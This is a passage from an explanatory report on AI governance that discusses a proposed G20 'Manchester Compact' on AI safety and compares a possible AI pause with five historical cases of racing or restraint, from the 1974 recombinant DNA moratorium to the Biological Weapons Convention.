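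Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement. Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. The compact would rest on the four principles he set out in response to UK AISI's letter: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. UK AISI will propose technical standards, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

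None of the compact's promises limits AI training or capability. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and members adopt them by consensus, so the least willing government shapes the text. The compact's value would depend on whether members turned its promises into domestic law.

Britain's main asset is UK AISI, but Britain can't compel companies based abroad and doesn't control the chip supply. For the compact to be more than a declaration, Washington and Beijing would have to accept common tests. It would also need some assurance that testers would see models before companies used them internally, and an agreed response to a bad result. Burnham has so far asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help.

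He also acknowledges that the world can't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times. If models' hacking abilities keep growing at the pace UK AISI measured in February, models will be able to complete hacking tasks more than five times as long by the time the leaders meet. Standards written for the models of 2026 would be out of date by then, so the compact would need a way to revise them between summits.

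## What earlier choices to race or hold back research led to

Governments and scientists were choosing between racing and holding back research long before AI. They sometimes held back without knowing whether others would follow, and sometimes raced against a rival whose progress they couldn't see. In five of these cases, we can now compare what they expected with what happened.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

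In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a cancer gene and infect people. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and seven colleagues wrote an open letter asking scientists to stop some of this work until an international conference could assess the hazards. The letter appeared in *Science* that July, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the group considered the most dangerous experiments to be those that used animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

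The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but by all accounts everyone complied. The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume the research under strict rules, with the tightest containment for the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The American National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976, and other countries adopted similar ones.

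Berg (2004) acknowledges in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since the moratorium without any documented harm to public health, and that the colleagues who saw no danger at the time were right. There was probably no disaster to prevent, so the moratorium isn't evidence that pauses prevent disasters. It does show that experts can stop briefly, agree on rules and start again, and that stopping for a danger that turned out not to exist delayed their work by less than a year.

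Berg attributes the success partly to timing, because the scientists raised the risk themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed. He doubts that the same approach would work where economic interests are strong. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said that the technique had no practical application yet. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) points out that commercial hopes already existed, and these soon strained the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

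AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from the models they would have to hold back. The biologists who signed Berg's letter controlled their own experiments, but most of the AI employees who signed the July 2026 statement can't stop a training run.

### The pause on gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, sometimes to find out whether it could evolve to spread more easily among people. After two groups made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals, flu researchers stopped such work for about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The government intervened after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories in 2014.

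In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new federal funding for work "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The government explained a month later that it had stopped work under existing contracts but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Officials expected to have a new policy within a year, but NIH did not lift the pause until 19 December 2017, after three years and two months (NIH, 2017).

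The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reported that some of the other projects were out of date by the time the pause ended. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a leading flu researcher in Wisconsin, said his team would now propose experiments it had been unable to do, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

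Nobody seems to have measured whether the pause made an accident less likely or how much useful knowledge it kept researchers from gaining. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said these experiments had "done almost nothing" to prepare the world for a pandemic, while NIH's director, Francis Collins, called them important for developing countermeasures.

The pause also affected other countries because the United States funds research abroad. A Dutch laboratory had to put bird flu proposals on hold. But scientists with private or foreign money could continue, and the pause's definition of restricted research did not cover some American-funded work abroad.

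In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause covered a coronavirus project run by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, partly through the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the planned hybrid viruses were not reasonably likely to become more dangerous to mammals. EcoHealth had to stop and report immediately if any of the viruses grew faster than a set limit, and NIH kept the reporting condition after the pause ended.

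The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that NIH failed for nearly two years to follow up on a progress report due in September 2019. When NIH read the report, it concluded that EcoHealth should have reported one result immediately, which EcoHealth disputes. The auditors did not assess the science or NIH's 2016 decision, so their findings are evidence of weak monitoring but not of Covid-19's origin.

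Officials had to judge whether an experiment met the definition before anyone had done it, the same difficulty that capability thresholds pose for AI.

American officials are still struggling to define "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A policy announced in July 2026 prohibits federal funding for such research on any biological agent, and violators can lose funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch has long wanted tighter rules, but he thinks this policy could be too loose or too strict.

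The comparison with AI is weakest on funding. Withholding grants can stop virus research that depends on public money, but it would hardly affect frontier AI, which private investors finance.

### The limits on stem cell funding, 2001–09

The American limits on stem cell research come closest to measuring how one country's restraint affects its scientific standing. In 1998, scientists in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining the cells destroyed embryos, and on 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. States and private donors could still pay for work on new lines. President Barack Obama ended the limits in March 2009.

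To estimate how American stem cell research would have developed without the limits, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared it with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. RNA interference was also a breakthrough of 1998 that began in the United States, but it faced no new restrictions. They counted how often American and foreign scientists later cited 16 early stem cell papers and about 50 papers on RNA interference.

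To illustrate the method, suppose that before 2001 American and foreign scientists each produced 100 follow-up papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. Some years later, for every 100 foreign papers in each field, there are 90 American papers on RNA interference but only 54 on stem cells. The fall from 100 to 90 reflects the general growth of science abroad. Without the limits, the American figure for stem cells should also have fallen to 90, so the shortfall is 36 papers out of 90, or 40%.

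The study estimates that American output was 35–40% below the expected level overall. The shortfall was about half in 2001 and 59% in 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically detectable. If expected output had been the same every year, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 would still add up to almost three years of missing American research.

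Scientists with money and contacts recovered fastest. Output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and by 46% at other institutions, and the top universities had almost caught up after 2003. Harvard's stem cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, but its researchers had to keep stem cell work physically separate from anything that used federal money. Papers written with foreign partners fell only in 2001.

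Part of the decline may have come from uncertainty rather than the limits. Research takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a policy announced in August 2001 could hardly have halved that year's output. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists had already become cautious after Bush won the election. If so, months of public debate about whether to restrict AI research could slow some of it before any law passed. Measured against other kinds of stem cell research, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003, perhaps because scientists had moved between the two fields.

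*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect. It counted every paper on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as for papers on RNA interference. But only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the field's first five years, when the shortfall was worst, so the shortfall would barely affect a total for the whole period. Both studies are consistent with a sharp setback followed by a recovery.

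Vakili and colleagues give more credit to American states, which provided $250 million in 2007, but Furman and colleagues point out that the recovery began before most of the state money arrived.

Britain, Israel and several Asian countries took advantage of American reluctance by increasing their commitment to the field. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described that reluctance as an opportunity. Even so, no other country published nearly as many papers as the United States. Britain was second, with 8%.

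American scientists could turn to other funders, but AI companies would have no such alternative under a law that stopped them from training models. A better comparison may be the ten countries, including Germany and Japan, that Vakili and colleagues class as having tighter constraints, typically legal bans. Those countries produced 25% of papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells, and they didn't recover as the Americans did. Scientists' own reluctance to use embryos may explain some of that gap.

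The field was also small and open. NIH spent about $24 million on it in 2005, and anyone could read the results and join in later. A country that fell behind in AI might find it harder to catch up if AI were by then speeding up its own development.

### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

According to Time, a few physicists asked colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany couldn't use it. A French team published its results on chain reactions anyway. American and British journals later stopped publishing such research, but a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed its absence. In 1942 he warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

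President Franklin Roosevelt chose to race Germany to build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, but the Americans didn't know that. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

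Racing was a reasonable choice given what Roosevelt knew. German chemists had discovered fission, and a Nazi bomb would have been catastrophic. The lack of any serious review once that threat had gone is harder to defend, though by then officials also hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union got the design of the plutonium bomb from spies and tested a close copy in August 1949. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. The Americans had earlier overestimated Germany's progress, so it is hard to draw a simple rule from the case, such as always assuming that rivals are further behind than they seem.

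The "missile gap" began with another overestimate. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In his 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy promised to close the gap. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had dozens.

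The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union, which was behind, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference, and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to produce an arms race.

An error that large is unlikely for AI models that are already public, because anyone can test them. Estimates of unreleased models and hidden computing power could be much less accurate. The commission that proposed a Manhattan-style programme for AI should also copy the Strasbourg mission and set a date for checking whether the rival is as advanced as people believe.

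The atomic bomb was a single device with a clear test of success, built by a government that controlled the whole project and had no customers. Companies, by contrast, improve AI gradually and sell each version. The bomb's makers also didn't have to worry that it would develop its own aims.

### The ban on biological weapons

The United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969 under President Richard Nixon. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it set up no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

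The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that it presented as civilian. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. They also used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the dangers that had worried Berg's group. Critics later faulted the Asilomar conference for leaving biological warfare out of its discussions.

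In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

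The American government kept to its decision, and the Soviet advantage never proved decisive, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up advanced AI while a rival secretly continued might have no equivalent protection.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were also running a secret programme. If other Soviet officials shared that belief, inspections might have helped by showing that the other side was complying, as well as by catching cheats. Governments negotiated from 1995 over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. Companies could make the same complaint about inspectors in AI data centres.

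The Biological Weapons Convention may have discouraged countries from building biological weapons, but nobody can reliably count secret programmes. Compliance is hard to verify because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is harder to disguise, so limits on large training runs should be easier to verify. A ban on research into better training methods would be about as hard to verify as the convention.

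### How AI compares with the five cases

| Case | Commercial value | Ease of detection | Number of actors | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Hoped for, none yet | Low; ordinary laboratories | A small group of specialists | Disputed, but enough for a short pause |
| Gain-of-function research | Low | Moderate for funded work, low otherwise | 21 paused projects, plus others abroad | Experts split |
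| Stem cells | Hoped for, mostly distant | High, since scientists published | Few laboratories at first, then many countries | A moral dispute about embryos, not about safety |
| Atomic bomb and missiles | Little at the time | Low until troops or satellites arrived | A few governments | Wide fear of the rival, dispute over the weapons |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Very low | Many states, two large past programmes | Broad in public, ignored in secret |
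| Frontier AI | Very high | High for the largest training runs, low for better methods | A handful of companies, two leading governments | Experts and governments split |

AI differs most from the five cases in its commercial value. Nobody in those cases gave up a product that was already earning large sums, so none of them is good evidence that AI companies would comply with an unenforced moratorium. The biologists of 1974 faced a much smaller temptation, and the insulin team broke the rules soon after a valuable product came within reach.

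AI looks more promising on the number of actors, since few companies can train a frontier model and most of them answer to one of two governments. But the atomic bomb and biological weapons show that having few actors isn't enough when each can hide its work or misjudge the others'.

Whether disagreement about the danger can block a restriction depends on who has to consent to it. Berg's moratorium needed almost every specialist to cooperate, so a determined minority could probably have ended it. Bush did not need specialists to agree in order to limit federal funding, and neither did the officials who paused virus research. A law on AI could likewise work without a consensus among experts, but a treaty would need the consent of both the United States and China.

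These cases are famous ones, not a random sample, so they show what can happen but not how often. Other cases could give a different impression. For example, replacing the biological treaty with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 would make bans look more effective. Unlike the biological treaty, the convention has inspectors, and in 2023 they confirmed that its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. However, Syria joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons.
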